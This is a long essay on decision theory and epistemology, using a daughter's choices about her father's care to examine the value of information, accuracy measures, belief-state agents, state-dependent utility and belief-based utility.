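The new mean lies two-thirds of the way from Ana's old mean to the nurse's figure, because the nurse's assessment is twice as precise as Ana's initial estimate. If the nurse says 52, Ana should order 48. The assessment reduces her expected loss from 100 to 33.3, so it is worth 66.7 to her. A second, equally good assessment would reduce the loss by only another 13.3, to 20.

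Here any error in the mean adds to Ana's expected loss, although small errors add little. Ordering the nurse's 52 hours instead of 48 would add 16, and ordering 49 would add 1. Errors about the rest of the distribution don't affect this month's order. If Ana has the right mean but underestimates her uncertainty, she still orders the right number of hours, though she may give too little weight to the next report.

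When Ana's mean estimate is 48 hours, she orders 48, just as she would if she knew that he needed 48. Control theorists call this property certainty equivalence. It also holds for some systems that are controlled over time, such as a spacecraft that drifts off course while its sensors give noisy readings. In the standard case, the spacecraft's position responds linearly to its thrusters and to random disturbances, the readings are linear with normally distributed noise, and the penalty to be minimized is quadratic. The best controller then estimates the current position and applies the correction that would be best if the estimate were exact. Engineers can therefore design the estimator and the control rule separately, although uncertainty still makes the results worse.

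Certainty equivalence fails if the loss is lopsided. Suppose the loss is proportional to the number of missing or surplus hours of care, and each missing hour is three times as bad as each surplus hour. Ana should keep adding hours until the probability that her father needs more has fallen to a quarter. With a mean of 48 and a variance of 33.3, that happens at about 52 hours. The more uncertain she is, the further above the mean she should go.

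It can also fail when the effect of the action is uncertain, even if the loss is quadratic. Suppose Ana knows that her father needs 48 hours of useful help but doesn't know how good the agency's carer is. An hour of the carer's time provides one useful hour on average, with a variance of 0.25. If she orders a hours, her expected loss is (48 − a)² + 0.25a², which is smallest at 38.4 hours. Ordering more care increases the uncertainty about how much useful help her father will get, so she should order less than she would if she were sure of the carer.

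A third exception arises when the action affects what the agent will learn. Cutting the hours for a month might show Ana how well her father copes alone. That could be worth doing even if the cut is not the best order for this month, because what she learns would improve every later order. This exception doesn't apply to the spacecraft example, since the thruster settings don't affect how precise the later readings are.

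### Is accuracy valuable for itself?

The only reason given so far for Ana to want an accurate estimate is its use in decisions. Some philosophers think accuracy is good apart from its uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes their method as decision theory with states of belief in place of actions and purely epistemic value in place of ordinary utility. According to *Epistemic Decision Theory's Reckoning*, James Joyce, a leading defender of the approach, holds that the constraints on a measure of accuracy don't depend on anyone's preferences or interests.

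In 1998 Joyce used this idea to argue that credences should obey the laws of probability. Suppose Ana has a credence of 0.3 that her father is ill and 0.8 that he is well, which add up to more than 1. Her total Brier penalty is 1.13 if he is ill and 0.13 if he is well. Credences of 0.25 and 0.75 would reduce those penalties to 1.125 and 0.125. The second pair is more accurate whether he is ill or well, so Ana has a reason to abandon the first even if she never has to act on either. Joyce proved that, on any measure of accuracy meeting his conditions, for every set of credences that breaks the laws of probability, there is another that obeys them and is more accurate whatever the truth is.

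However, the argument depends on the measure. Suppose one ball will be drawn from an urn containing a red, a green and a blue ball. A person with a credence of 1/3 in each colour has a total plain distance from the truth of 4/3. A person with a credence of 0 in each colour has a total distance of only 1, although those credences are absurd because one of the colours must come up. A defender of pure accuracy has to explain why plain distance is the wrong measure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences*, Leitgeb and Pettigrew's attempt to single out the Brier score assumes a notion of distance that rules out plain distance without giving a reason.

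Other attempts do better, including Williams and Pettigrew's. They start from Ramsey's remark that someone equally confident that each yellow toadstool is unwholesome should match that confidence to the proportion that are. They require that, when someone gives every claim in a group the same credence, the most accurate credence is the proportion of those claims that are true. Together with two technical conditions, this yields exactly the continuous, additive accuracy measures that are strictly proper, but doesn't select one of them.

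Deriving a measure of accuracy from decisions explains why the measure should be proper, because every mixture of decisions produces a proper measure and so none can produce the plain distance. It also explains which proper measure to use, since that depends on the decisions a person expects. This is a good reason to think usefulness accounts for much of what philosophers say about accuracy. It doesn't show that accuracy has no other value, and Levinstein doesn't claim that it does.

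Truth monism makes a similar claim about belief in general. Ahlstrom-Vig and Grimm (2012), in *Getting it Right*, define it as the view that only true beliefs have fundamental epistemic value, so that good evidence is valuable because it makes true belief more likely. One objection is that some truths seem worthless. It is better to know that the expansion of the universe is accelerating than to know whether the number of people who have ever visited the David Hume memorial is even. Ahlstrom-Vig and Grimm reply that monism doesn't require every true belief to have this value. A true belief is valuable to the extent that it answers a question we want answered, whether for practical reasons or out of curiosity. The question about the memorial would become significant if we had a large bet on the answer.

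This reply makes truth monism weaker than it first appears. Ahlstrom-Vij and Grimm measure epistemic value by the goals of inquiry, and people inquire for many reasons. An inquiry can aim at a true belief that is worth having only because of a bet. Accuracy may therefore be what makes an estimate good as an estimate even if nobody wants it for its own sake. Curiosity is better evidence of an intrinsic concern for accuracy, because it can persist when m(q) is zero at every threshold and all estimates are equally useful.

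### Evidence on matters that serve no goal

Thomas Kelly argued in 2003 that usefulness can't fully explain our reasons for belief, because evidence gives us such reasons even when the truth serves none of our goals. Willoughby (2022), in *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism*, discusses a case based on Kelly's. Max has missed the finale of his favourite television series and wants to watch the repeat without knowing whether a certain character dies. A colleague who thinks Max has already seen it says that the character dies. Believing this serves no obvious goal of Max's and frustrates one, yet he still seems to have a reason to believe it. Kelly considered the reply that everyone has the goal of believing the truth, but rejected it because he thought people don't generally have that goal.

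Instrumentalists, who think we should follow evidence because doing so is useful, have several answers. Some point out that a seemingly useless truth may become useful, as knowing the state beverage of Delaware would be on a quiz show. Others say that people who ignore evidence when little is at stake may be unable to follow it when a lot is. The first answer fits the derivation from decisions, since a strictly proper score requires only that a person give some weight, however small, to decisions at almost every threshold. But a small chance of future use provides only a small reason, and it is hard to believe that this reason outweighs Max's interest in his evening.

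Willoughby gives up trying to find a goal in every case. He calls following the evidence an embedded goal, like health, which helps people get nearly everything they want whether or not they think of it as a goal. For an ordinary person in Max's position, following the evidence would serve many aims, including keeping his colleague's respect. Willoughby says that someone whose only goal was to believe that the character survived would have no epistemic reason to believe his colleague. We think otherwise, he says, because treating evidence as always binding is a good rule of thumb that fails in such a strange case. He adds that his opponents have to accept as a coincidence that people learned to value following the evidence because it was useful and then found it valuable in some unrelated way.

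The comparison with health convincingly explains why people care about evidence in general. The point about the colleague's respect is weaker, because Max could keep that respect by pretending to agree. Willoughby answers a similar objection by saying that few people could keep up the pretence in everything they do, but Max needs to keep it up only until the evening. Kelly's case also does little to show that accuracy is valuable for its own sake. Max's evidence may support the belief that the character dies, and a reasonable person may be unable to avoid believing it, but Max would much rather have no accurate belief on the subject until that evening. Kelly's premise that people often don't have the goal of believing the truth counts against the idea that everyone cares intrinsically about accuracy on every subject. It is compatible with a narrower concern, such as a daughter's wish to know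 what happened to her father.

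## Why does the true value matter to someone who acts only on estimates?

Ana can act only on her estimate of her father's condition. Even if she cared only about what she will later believe about it, she would usually have as much reason to improve his actual condition as if she cared about the condition itself. Another argument seems to support the view that she cares only about her estimate, because we can always replace a utility that depends on his actual condition with one that depends only on what she observes and does, without changing any of her choices.

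### Averaging out the hidden state

Suppose Ana wants her father to be well and phones him before deciding whether to visit. If he sounds bad, her probability that he is ill is about 0.77. The expected utility is then 39.0 for visiting and 22.6 for staying at home. The table also includes the corresponding figures for a call in which he sounds fine.

| | He sounds bad | He sounds fine |
|---|---|---|
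| Visit | 39.0 | 66.5 |
| Stay at home | 22.6 | 91.3 |

A woman with no interest in anybody's health could have these same four numbers simply as her tastes. She most likes staying at home after hearing a cheerful voice, and least likes staying at home after hearing a weak one. She would visit after a bad-sounding call and stay at home after a fine-sounding one, as Ana does. If she also gave 70 to staying at home without a call and 58 to visiting without one, the call would be worth the same 5.1 to her.

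The construction is general. Let o stand for everything an agent observes, a for everything it does and s for the hidden state. Define a new utility by averaging the old one over the hidden state:

U′(o, a) = Σₛ P(s | o, a) U(a, s).

Any plan has the same expected value under U and U′, because averaging over the hidden state first and then over the observations gives the same number as averaging over both at once. So the best plan under U is also the best plan under U′, and we cannot tell which utility someone has from her choices alone, however many we observe.

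The two accounts aren't equally believable. The numbers in the table depend on Ana's probabilities. If her father's medical history had put the risk of illness at 0.1 instead of 0.3, a visit after a bad-sounding call would have been worth 51.2 and staying at home 52.9, so she would have stayed. The woman with a taste for phone calls can match this only if her tastes also vary with the medical history of a man she doesn't care about, and in exactly the right way for every history he might have. Ana's concern for her father explains the whole pattern with a handful of numbers. That simplicity is a good reason to think she cares about him, though her choices fit either account.

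### Acting on a belief state

Computer scientists use the same idea to design agents that act many times in a row. Kaelbling et al. (1998) describe a partially observable Markov decision process. At each step the agent acts, the hidden state changes with a probability that depends on the old state and the action, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the new state. Its reward depends on the true state. They divide the agent into an estimator, which keeps a probability for each possible state, and a policy, which uses those probabilities, called the belief state, to choose an action. Given the belief state, knowing more about the past would not help the agent do better.

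In their example, an agent is somewhere in a row of four squares. The third square is the goal, and the other three look alike. When the agent tries to move one square east or west, it succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise goes the opposite way. It stays put if a move would take it off the row. It starts with a probability of 1/3 for each square except the goal. If it tries to go east and doesn't see the goal, its probabilities for the first, second and fourth squares become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second attempt with the same result, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so it should now go west. It has seen the same thing throughout, and has learned its likely position only by remembering what it did.

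To find the best policy, Kaelbling et al. replace the reward for being in a state with a reward for a belief state b:

ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a),

where R(s, a) is the original reward. They concede that this looks odd, since the agent now seems to be rewarded for "merely believing that it is in good states". Their answer is that the estimator uses a correct model of the world, so b gives the true probabilities of the states and ρ is the reward the agent should really expect. The agent can't do better by deciding to think well of its position, because the estimator's rule is fixed and the policy chooses only actions.

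### Wanting only a better estimate

Suppose now that Ana cares only about the estimate. She wants to end up assigning a high probability to her father being well, and her utility is 100 times that probability. There are no flights this month, so she can't visit. She is going to phone him, and she expects one of two results. With probability 0.31 he will sound bad, and her probability that he is well will fall to 0.226. With probability 0.69 he will sound fine, and it will rise to 0.913. The average is 0.31 × 0.226 + 0.69 × 0.913 = 0.70, which is her current probability.

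Phoning therefore gives her no expected gain. Nor does a doctor's report or a neighbour's opinion, since each could disappoint her as well as cheer her up. But suppose her father is not yet ill, and she can hire a carer to make sure he eats properly and takes his pills. This would cut his risk of falling ill from 0.3 to 0.1.

| | Chance he sounds bad | Her probability he is well, if he sounds bad | Chance he sounds fine | Her probability he is well, if he sounds fine | Average |
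|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carer | 0.31 | 0.226 | 0.69 | 0.913 | 0.70 |
| Carer | 0.17 | 0.529 | 0.83 | 0.976 | 0.90 |

Hiring the carer raises her expected later probability from 0.70 to 0.90, which is worth 20 to her. A daughter who wants her father to be well, and gets 100 if he is and 0 if he isn't, would also gain 20. Both would pay up to 20 for the carer.

The agreement doesn't depend on these numbers. Let a be what Ana does now and e the evidence she will get later. Her expected later probability is

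Σₑ P(e | a) P(well | e, a) = Σₑ P(well and e | a) = P(well | a).

The first step is the definition of conditional probability. The second holds because she will get exactly one of the possible pieces of evidence, so the separate chances of "well and e" add up to the whole chance that he is well. This is a case of the law of total expectation, which applies to any quantity W that depends on the hidden state:

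E[ E(W | e, a) | a ] = E(W | a).

The left side is the estimate of W that Ana expects to have later if she does a. The right side is the value of W that she expects now if she does a. A daughter who cares about the estimate maximises the left side, and one who cares about the state maximises the right. Since the two sides are equal for every action, the daughters rank all actions alike and would pay the same amount to switch from one action to another.

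The result also follows from the rule Kaelbling et al. give for updating a belief state. If T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of then observing o, the new probability of s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | a, b).

Multiplying this by P(o | a, b), the chance of observing o, and summing over all the observations cancels the denominators. The O's sum to 1, which leaves Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s), the probability of s′ after the action and before any observation. In the row of squares, for example, the agent's first attempt to go east has a 1/3 chance of reaching the goal. Afterwards the agent will be certain whether it is there, and the average of its later probabilities is again 1/3.

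The estimate has to be of the same thing the other daughter cares about. When flights resume, a daughter who wants only to believe that her father is not ill has no reason to visit, because a visit doesn't prevent illness. One who wants a high estimate of his wellbeing, on the scale from 0 to 100, has a reason to visit after a bad-sounding call, because doing so would raise that estimate from 22.6 to 69.0. That gain of 46.4 is more than the 30 she gives up by visiting.

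### Four conditions

The proof assumes that Ana will remember what she did, that she updates by Bayes' rule on the same model she plans with, that her utility is linear in probability, and that she will have a later belief. If any of these assumptions fails, the two daughters may choose differently.

Suppose Ana will forget that she hired the carer, and will interpret the phone call as if the risk of illness were still 0.3. Her father will still sound fine more often than he would have without a carer, so her later probability that he is well will average about 0.80. That is better than 0.70 but well short of 0.90, and the carer is now worth 9.6 to her. She would refuse at a price of 15, while a daughter who wants her father to be well would still agree. A free cure whose result Ana never learns distinguishes a concern for the state from a concern for fit, but it doesn't distinguish a concern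 for the state from a concern for the estimate, because she would remember accepting the cure and would think better of her father's chances for the rest of her life.

The condition on updating fails if Ana can foresee that she will misread the evidence. She may know that her father sometimes hides an illness, and also that a cheerful voice will make her certain he is well. The call would then raise her expected later probability that he is well from 0.70 to 0.76 without doing him any good, so she would have a reason to phone just for the comfort. Coaching him to sound cheerful would comfort her even more, and would be a form of tampering. However, the agreement between the two daughters does not require Ana's model to be correct. If the carer is useless but Ana believes otherwise, both daughters will hire the carer and waste the same money. Kaelbling et al. assume a correct model because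 they want the agent to do well in fact.

Linearity matters because the law of total expectation fixes only the average of Ana's later probabilities. If she could sleep only when she was at least 95 per cent sure that her father was well, she would also care how those probabilities were spread around the average.

Finally, if Ana cares only about her own estimate, she has a reason to hire the carer only if she will have later beliefs, though she doesn't need later evidence. If she hires the carer and never hears of her father again, her probability that he is well will stay at 0.90 instead of 0.70. A note published with *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of paying to have one's name etched on a plaque on a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. We would care whether the name was really there, even though someone could remove the plaque at the last minute and we might never find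 out. A person who cared only about her own estimate would still have some reason to pay for stronger bolts, because she would remember paying for them, but she would have none if she were going to have no further beliefs. If Ana is dying and can provide for a carer in her will, doing so is worth 20 to her if she wants her father to be well, but no more than the comfort of her last hours if she wants only to believe that he is.

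### What the estimate settles and what the truth settles

Suppose two women in Ana's position hear their fathers sound equally fine on the phone, but one father is healthy and the other is sick. Both women will stay at home. If they care about the state, each has an expected utility of 91.3, which is the right number to choose by. But the woman whose father is healthy actually gets 100, and the other gets 0.

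If the two women instead care only about the estimate, they get 91.3 each. After the call, the truth makes no further difference to them unless more news arrives, but before the call it does. Such a daughter can expect to end up with a probability of 0.84 that her father is well if he is well, and 0.36 if he is ill. His true condition therefore makes a difference of about 48 to her on average, compared with 100 to a daughter who wants him to be well.

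This raises a puzzle, because the carer is worth 20 to both of them. The carer adds 0.2 to the probability that he is well, which accounts for only 0.2 × 48 = 9.6 of that value. The other 10.4 comes from knowing that she hired a carer, which makes her more confident that he is well, however he sounds. If Ana will forget hiring the carer, the carer is worth only 9.6 to her, because forgetting removes the value of knowing and leaves the value that comes through his health.

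The two daughters' outcomes differ if the carer takes the money and never visits. The risk of illness remains 0.3, so a daughter who wants her father to be well gets 70 on average, less what she paid. A daughter who wants only to believe that he is well, and who doesn't find out about the fraud, gets 84 on average. They made the same choice for the same price, and it was equally reasonable for both. But the first daughter loses the whole 20 that a real carer would have been worth to her, while the second loses only about 6, because her father sounds bad somewhat more often than he would have with a real carer.

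*Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (Dixon, 2026) recommends checking an AI system's beliefs, forecasts, actions and results separately, because a system may forecast well and still decide badly, or hold poor beliefs and do well by luck. In the paper's case study, an investment agent estimates which of several hidden conditions the economy is in. The agent kept giving a high probability to "crisis" although markets turned out fairly calm. Dixon suggests that the "crisis" category may have come to include other kinds of trouble, such as recession fears and geopolitical shocks. If so, an agent could update correctly within its own categories and still be wrong about the actual economy, on which its returns depend.

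### Concerns that make no difference to choices

The calculations so far have dealt with states that Ana can influence. People also care about states they can't influence. The Pointers Problem gives the example of valuing the happiness of people one will never meet, even though nothing one does will noticeably affect it.

Let z be the health of a stranger in a distant town, and suppose we add a term k(z) to Ana's utility. Nothing she does affects z, so for every action a

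E[U + k(z) | a] = E[U | a] + E[k(z)].

The last term is the same for every action, so it changes neither the order of Ana's expected utilities nor the differences between them. It therefore can't affect what she would pay for anything, including news of the stranger. The part of her utility that depended only on her father's health dropped out of the value of the phone call in the same way. Suppose the stranger's being well adds 1,000 units to her utility, adds nothing or subtracts 1,000. Her choices would be the same whether she wished him well, had no feelings about him or wished him dead.

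The same reasoning lets people make decisions without first working out how the whole world is doing. If someone's utility is a sum of separate terms and a decision affects only one of them, she can compare her options by that term alone, even if the others matter far more to her.

The argument works only if the terms are separate and Ana believes she has no influence over the stranger's health. If his suffering would make a holiday less enjoyable for her, his health would affect how good one of her options is, and her concern could affect her travel plans. If she believed that prayer could heal him, her concern could lead her to pray, whether or not prayer works.

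Poor estimates also limit what we can infer from a person's choices, even when she has strong preferences. In another example from The Pointers Problem, an AI system tries to learn what someone values by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. The pictures rarely show a mass killing in an obscure country, so she usually ranks a world with one no lower than a world without one. But if she sees news photographs of mass graves, she ranks that world low. Because her rankings follow her estimates of the worlds, the system may conclude that she prefers killings to go unreported, when she actually wants them not to happen.

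### Inferring beliefs and concerns from bets

Economists ran into a related problem when they tried to infer people's beliefs from their bets. The statistician Bruno de Finetti, like Ramsey and Savage, held that the odds at which someone will bet on an event reveal how probable she thinks the event is. This works if money is worth as much to her when the event happens as when it doesn't, which may not be true if she cares about the event.

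Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, describes a woman whose husband is paralysed by a neurological disease. She thinks the probability that he will recover within a year is 0.1. An insurer offers a policy that pays $100,000 if he remains paralysed. By her own estimate the expected payout is $90,000, but she will pay at most $10,000 because she values money much more if her husband recovers and they can spend it together. At her highest price, the $10,000 she loses if he recovers has to balance the net $90,000 she gains if he doesn't. With her probabilities, these balance if a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when he recovers. An insurer who assumed that a dollar is always worth the same to her would conclude that she puts the probability of recovery at 0.9.

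No number of further bets would correct the mistake. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, sets out the reason. The expected utility of a bet is a sum of terms, one for each state, and each term is the state's probability p multiplied by the utility u of the payoff. For any other positive probability q,

p × u = q × (p/q)u.

So we can replace her probabilities with any others that are positive and sum to 1, adjust the utility of money in each state to compensate, and predict the same choices. The bets determine only the product of each state's probability and the utility of money in it. They may not even show whether she thinks a state is possible, because, as Baccelli (2021) points out in *Expected Utility in 3D*, giving a state zero probability has the same effect on choices as not caring what one receives in it. If a woman is indifferent among all prizes payable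 only after her husband's death, she may be sure that he won't die, or money may mean nothing to her if he does.

We also can't infer from the wife's bets how much she wants her husband to recover, even if we know her probabilities. Suppose we add a million units to her utility if he recovers, whatever she has bet. Since her bets don't affect his recovery, this adds the same amount to the expected utility of every bet, just as the stranger's health did for Ana, so it doesn't change which bet she prefers. How much she values an extra dollar in a state is different from how much she values the state itself. She might value money more if he stayed paralysed, because of the medical bills, and still want his recovery more than anything.

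Savage acknowledged the problem of inferring beliefs and was willing to accept it until someone found a better approach. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, sorts the proposed remedies into three groups. Some economists ask people to make hypothetical choices, for instance with stipulated probabilities. Others observe choices by people who can influence which state occurs, or give people information and observe how their choices change. Tsakas's own method is to ask the wife to bet on something she has no stake in. Suppose she knows that her husband, who is unaware of it, has an even chance of receiving a new drug or a placebo in a trial. If he recovers, she won't care which he received, and the same is true if he doesn't. We can therefore offer her bets on whether he received the placebo, first supposing that he recovers and then supposing that he remains paralysed, and infer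 her probabilities directly from the odds she accepts.

Say her bets imply a probability of 0.25 that he had the placebo if he recovers and 0.5625 if he doesn't. These two must average to the known probability of 0.5, weighted by her overall probability r that he recovers:

0.25r + 0.5625(1 − r) = 0.5, so r = 0.2.

Her probability that he had the placebo and recovers is then 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Dividing this by 0.5, her probability that he had the placebo, gives 0.1 for his recovery on the placebo, which is what she believed before anyone mentioned the trial. If there is no trial, one can tell her that a doctor predicts recovery but has an even chance of being a charlatan, and then offer her bets on whether he is one. This version also works for facts that are already settled, such as whether Ana's father is ill today.

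The method seems a real advance for measuring beliefs, because its assumption is much easier to accept than the one it replaces. Tsakas also claims that once we know the wife's beliefs, her ordinary choices identify her utility in each state, which gives a precise meaning to the statement that she prefers her husband to recover. I think we need a further assumption about how her utilities in the two states compare before we can say which state she prefers, because adding a million units to her utility in just one state wouldn't change any of her bets.

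Choices that influence the state are more informative. The economist Jacques Drèze noticed in 1961 that they can also help to identify beliefs, as the example of Ana's carer shows. Ana's probabilities that her father is well and ill are 0.7 and 0.3 without the carer, and 0.9 and 0.1 with her. Suppose an observer claims that Ana's probabilities without the carer are really 0.5 and 0.5. To predict the same choices, he must multiply utility by 1.4 if her father is well and by 0.6 if he is ill. But if he keeps those multipliers, Ana's probabilities with the carer have to be about 0.64 and 0.17, which don't sum to 1, so the same rescaling can't fit both sets of probabilities.

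Baccelli's proof of the general result requires at least as many independent sets of probabilities as there are states. It also requires that influencing the state either not reduce the person's utility or reduce it by the same amount however she does it, and that the value of a payoff not depend on the state and the action in combination. Many economists have thought that such influence is the only way to identify beliefs from choices. Baccelli argues that it isn't strictly necessary, because some people who depart from expected utility theory also apply different probabilities to different options. Those who judge each option by the least favourable of several sets of probabilities are an example. He thinks the problem remains unsolved for someone who maximises expected utility and can't influence the state.

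Ana's influence also lets us measure how strongly she cares. If she expects the carer to cut the risk by 0.2 and will pay up to 20, then having her father well instead of ill must be worth 100 to her. We still don't know why, because by the law of total expectation she would pay the same 20 if she wanted only to believe that he was well.

Baccelli argues elsewhere that any complete solution to the economists' problem needs preferences that extend beyond choices, and regards this as the problem's main conceptual lesson. An account of Ana's concern for her father seems to need such preferences too. We could distinguish her concern from a wish to believe he is healthy by offering her a cure for him together with a drug that would make her forget the offer. Probably nobody will be able to make that offer, but we can ask her how she would respond to it.

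## What changes when people want a belief for its own sake?

Ana may want more from a phone call than help deciding whether to visit her father. If she enjoys thinking that he is well, part of her utility depends directly on what she believes. Economists call this belief-based utility. Molnar and Loewenstein trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, whose 1789 list of pleasures and pains included those of memory, imagination and expectation. The conventional view that beliefs are only inputs to decisions came later. George Stigler, who pioneered the economics of information, assumed that information is valuable only when it improves a choice, because this made its value easy to work out. Thomas Schelling helped revive the older view in his essay *The Mind as a Consuming Organ*. He observed that people "consume by thinking", for example about their children's health.

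A daughter may have a reason to seek news or to avoid it if her utility is a curved function of probability, but not if it is a straight line.

### Who wants news they cannot use?

Suppose Ana can't visit, and let q be her probability that her father is well, which is now 0.7. The table gives her expected utility for three ways her utility might depend on q. The doctor's report will move q to 1 or 0, and the call will move it to 0.913 or 0.226.

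| Ana's utility | No news | Phone call | Doctor's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| √q | 0.837 | 0.807 | 0.70 |
| q | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| q² | 0.49 | 0.591 | 0.70 |

With square-root utility, a probability of 0.7 already gives Ana most of the comfort of certainty. Good news from the doctor would add only 0.163 to her utility and bad news would take away 0.837, so she would rather not hear. With squared utility, the same probability gives her less than half the comfort of certainty, and she wants the report even though she can't act on it. In general, a person whose utility is concave in probability (its graph bends downward) never gains from news she can't use, and the more informative a signal is, the worse it is for her. If the graph bends upward, the reverse is true.

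The graph may also do neither. If Ana can sleep only when she is at least 95 per cent sure that her father is well, the call is useless to her, because it can't raise q above 0.913. The doctor's report gives her a 0.7 chance of a good night. But if she were already 96 per cent sure, she would sleep tonight anyway, and the report might keep her awake.

When flights resume, news can also improve her decision. The call is then worth 5.1 to her and the report 9, as before. Suppose she also gets 100√q from believing that her father is well. The call reduces her comfort by 3.0, so making it still gains her 2.1. The report reduces her comfort by 13.7, which is more than the 9 it is worth, so she would give something up to avoid it. Ana is weighing the same two concerns when she phones her father and when she refuses to speak to his doctor, though an observer might think her inconsistent.

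People may also care about when they hear, even if they are certain to hear eventually. Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, set out axioms for people who distinguish between lotteries by when their uncertainty resolves. They showed that no single utility function on the payoffs can represent such choices. Suppose the doctor will tell Ana the result either today or in December, and she can do nothing in the meantime. The possible outcomes and their probabilities are the same either way. But if she values her prospects while she waits by √q, waiting gives her 0.837 and hearing today gives her 0.70 on average, so she will ask him to wait. If she values them by q², she will ask to hear today.

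A daughter who wants the result today so that she can arrange leave wants it early for a practical reason, not for the sake of knowing. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) likewise separate the "pure psychic preference" for early or late news in Kreps and Porteus's model from the usefulness of learning one's future income in time to plan.

### Anticipation and chosen optimism

Caplin and Leahy (2001), in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, extended expected utility theory to include what people feel before uncertainty resolves. Such feelings can be strong. In one study described by Molnar and Loewenstein, some people chose to get a stronger electric shock immediately rather than wait longer for a weaker one. In another, most participants wanted to delay a hypothetical kiss from a film star, presumably so they could look forward to it.

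Caplin and Leahy show that anticipation can make a person's plans inconsistent over time. Suppose that on Monday Ana considers flying out on Friday. The trip would lower her expected utility from 70 to 58, a loss of 12, but knowing she was going would spare her a week of worry, worth 15 to her. So on Monday she wants to go. By Friday the week is over and only the loss of 12 remains, so she cancels. If she foresees this on Monday, booking the trip won't calm her. She would do better with a nonrefundable ticket. If the fare makes up 20 of the trip's total cost of 30, on Friday the trip will cost her only another 10 and do her father an expected 0.3 × 60 = 18 units of good, so she will go.

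Caplin and Leahy's theory concerns the feelings that come with a person's beliefs. In 2005 Brunnermeier and Parker, in *Optimal Expectations*, asked which beliefs would make a person happiest if she also had to act on them. They call her utility at any moment, including what she expects of the future, her felicity, and they call the average of her felicity over time her well-being. In a simple case with a period of anticipation followed by a period of results, and no discounting of the future, well-being is

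W = ½Ê[u] + ½E[u].

Here Ê is the average according to the beliefs she holds, and E is the average according to the true probabilities. Her actions maximise the first average, and her beliefs maximise the whole sum. The beliefs must obey the laws of probability, and she can't believe that something impossible will happen. For example, she may convince herself that her lottery ticket will win, but not that she will win without a ticket.

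If Ana's only decision is whether to visit, optimism doesn't make her decision worse. She would stay at home whether she believed the true probability that her father is ill, 0.3, or was certain that he was well. Certainty raises her anticipated utility from 70 to 100 and leaves her actual prospects at 70, so her well-being rises from 70 to 85.

Optimism has a cost when every change in belief changes what she does. Take her order for home care again, with its squared loss and her father's average need of 48 hours. Suppose that each hour he needs also lowers her utility by 4, because it means he is frailer. If she believes that he needs b hours fewer than he does, she orders b hours too few. Her well-being changes by

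½ × 4b − ½b².

A tenth of an hour of optimism adds 0.2 in pleasant anticipation and does 0.005 of harm through worse care. The best error is 2 hours, which adds 4 and does 2 of harm, while an error of 4 hours brings no net gain. Brunnermeier and Parker find the same pattern in saving and investment, where a small bias has a first-order benefit, proportional to its size, and a second-order loss, proportional to its square. If mistakes about care did twice as much harm, Ana's best error would be 1 hour. The theory therefore predicts that people will be more realistic when they have more to lose.

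Ana couldn't keep believing the figure was 46 hours if she knew that it was really 48 and that she believed 46 because it was pleasant. Brunnermeier and Parker accept this, and treat the process that sets beliefs as subconscious and hard-wired. Their theory is easier to accept as a prediction of the direction of people's errors than as a description of people choosing what to believe.

Testing for Huntington disease provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. Huntington is a fatal inherited brain disorder that usually appears in middle age. Each child of an affected parent has an even chance of inheriting it, and a genetic test can tell a healthy person whether she will develop it. In *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2013), Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey found that few people at risk took the test before they had symptoms, though it cost them little. Untested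 people were optimistic about their health and made decisions, such as when to retire, much as people without the disease do. People who knew they had the disease behaved quite differently.

A dislike of bad news could explain why people refuse the test, but not why they then plan as if they were healthy. Someone who put her risk at one half and preferred not to know more would still prepare somewhat for the disease. Oster and colleagues argue that Brunnermeier and Parker's theory accounts for both facts. The theory also fits their finding that people at greater risk were more likely to be tested, since planning for a healthy old age is a worse mistake for them. But the theory requires people to strike the best balance between comfort and good planning, and the evidence doesn't show that they do. Wishful thinking without any such balancing would produce much the same behaviour.

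### An altruist who wants to believe he has helped

Unlike a carrier of the Huntington gene, who will usually find out in the end, a donor to a distant charity may never learn what his gift did. In 1989 the economist James Andreoni proposed that people get a "warm glow" from giving, apart from the good the gift does. He and his colleagues later called the concept a placeholder for more specific accounts of why people give. *A theory of good intentions* (Niehaus, 2020) offers one such account, in which the glow comes from what the giver believes he has achieved.

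1. Nature settles a hidden fact θ, such as how well a charity's programme works.
2. The altruist sees a signal s₁ and forms beliefs.
3. He makes a decision d, such as how much to give.
4. He sees a second signal s₂ and forms his final beliefs.
5. He and the beneficiary receive their payoffs.

The beneficiary's payoff depends on d and the true θ. The altruist's payoff is

u(d) + E[v(d, θ)],

where u is his own interest in the decision, v is the value he places on the beneficiary's outcome, and the average uses his final beliefs. He chooses those beliefs to make the payoff as high as possible, subject to one limit, which is that he can't believe anything his evidence has ruled out. He therefore ends up certain of the most pleasing θ that is still possible, and his payoff from the beneficiary's outcome becomes

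v̄(d, s₁, s₂) = the largest v(d, θ) among the values of θ that s₁ and s₂ leave open.

The altruist in *A Theory of Good Intentions* (Niehaus 2017), an earlier version of the paper, is Don, a marketing executive in Manhattan who may give to an organisation that helps Ben, a farmer in Africa. Suppose that a gift costs Don 30 and that the programme has a 0.4 probability of working. If it works, the gift is worth 100 to Ben, and Don values Ben's gain at 100 too. If it doesn't, the gift is worth nothing to Ben. Don's expected payoff is therefore 0.4 × 100 − 30 = 10 if he gives and 0 if he doesn't.

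| | No news after giving | Full news after giving |
|---|---|---|
| No news before giving | 70 | 10 |
| Full news before giving | 28 | 28 |

If Don never hears anything, he gives, assumes that the programme works and gets a payoff of 100 − 30 = 70. If he will learn the truth only after deciding, he still gives, but he has a 0.6 chance of ending with −30, so his expected payoff is 10. If he learns the truth before deciding, he gives only if the programme works, so his expected payoff is 0.4 × 70 = 28.

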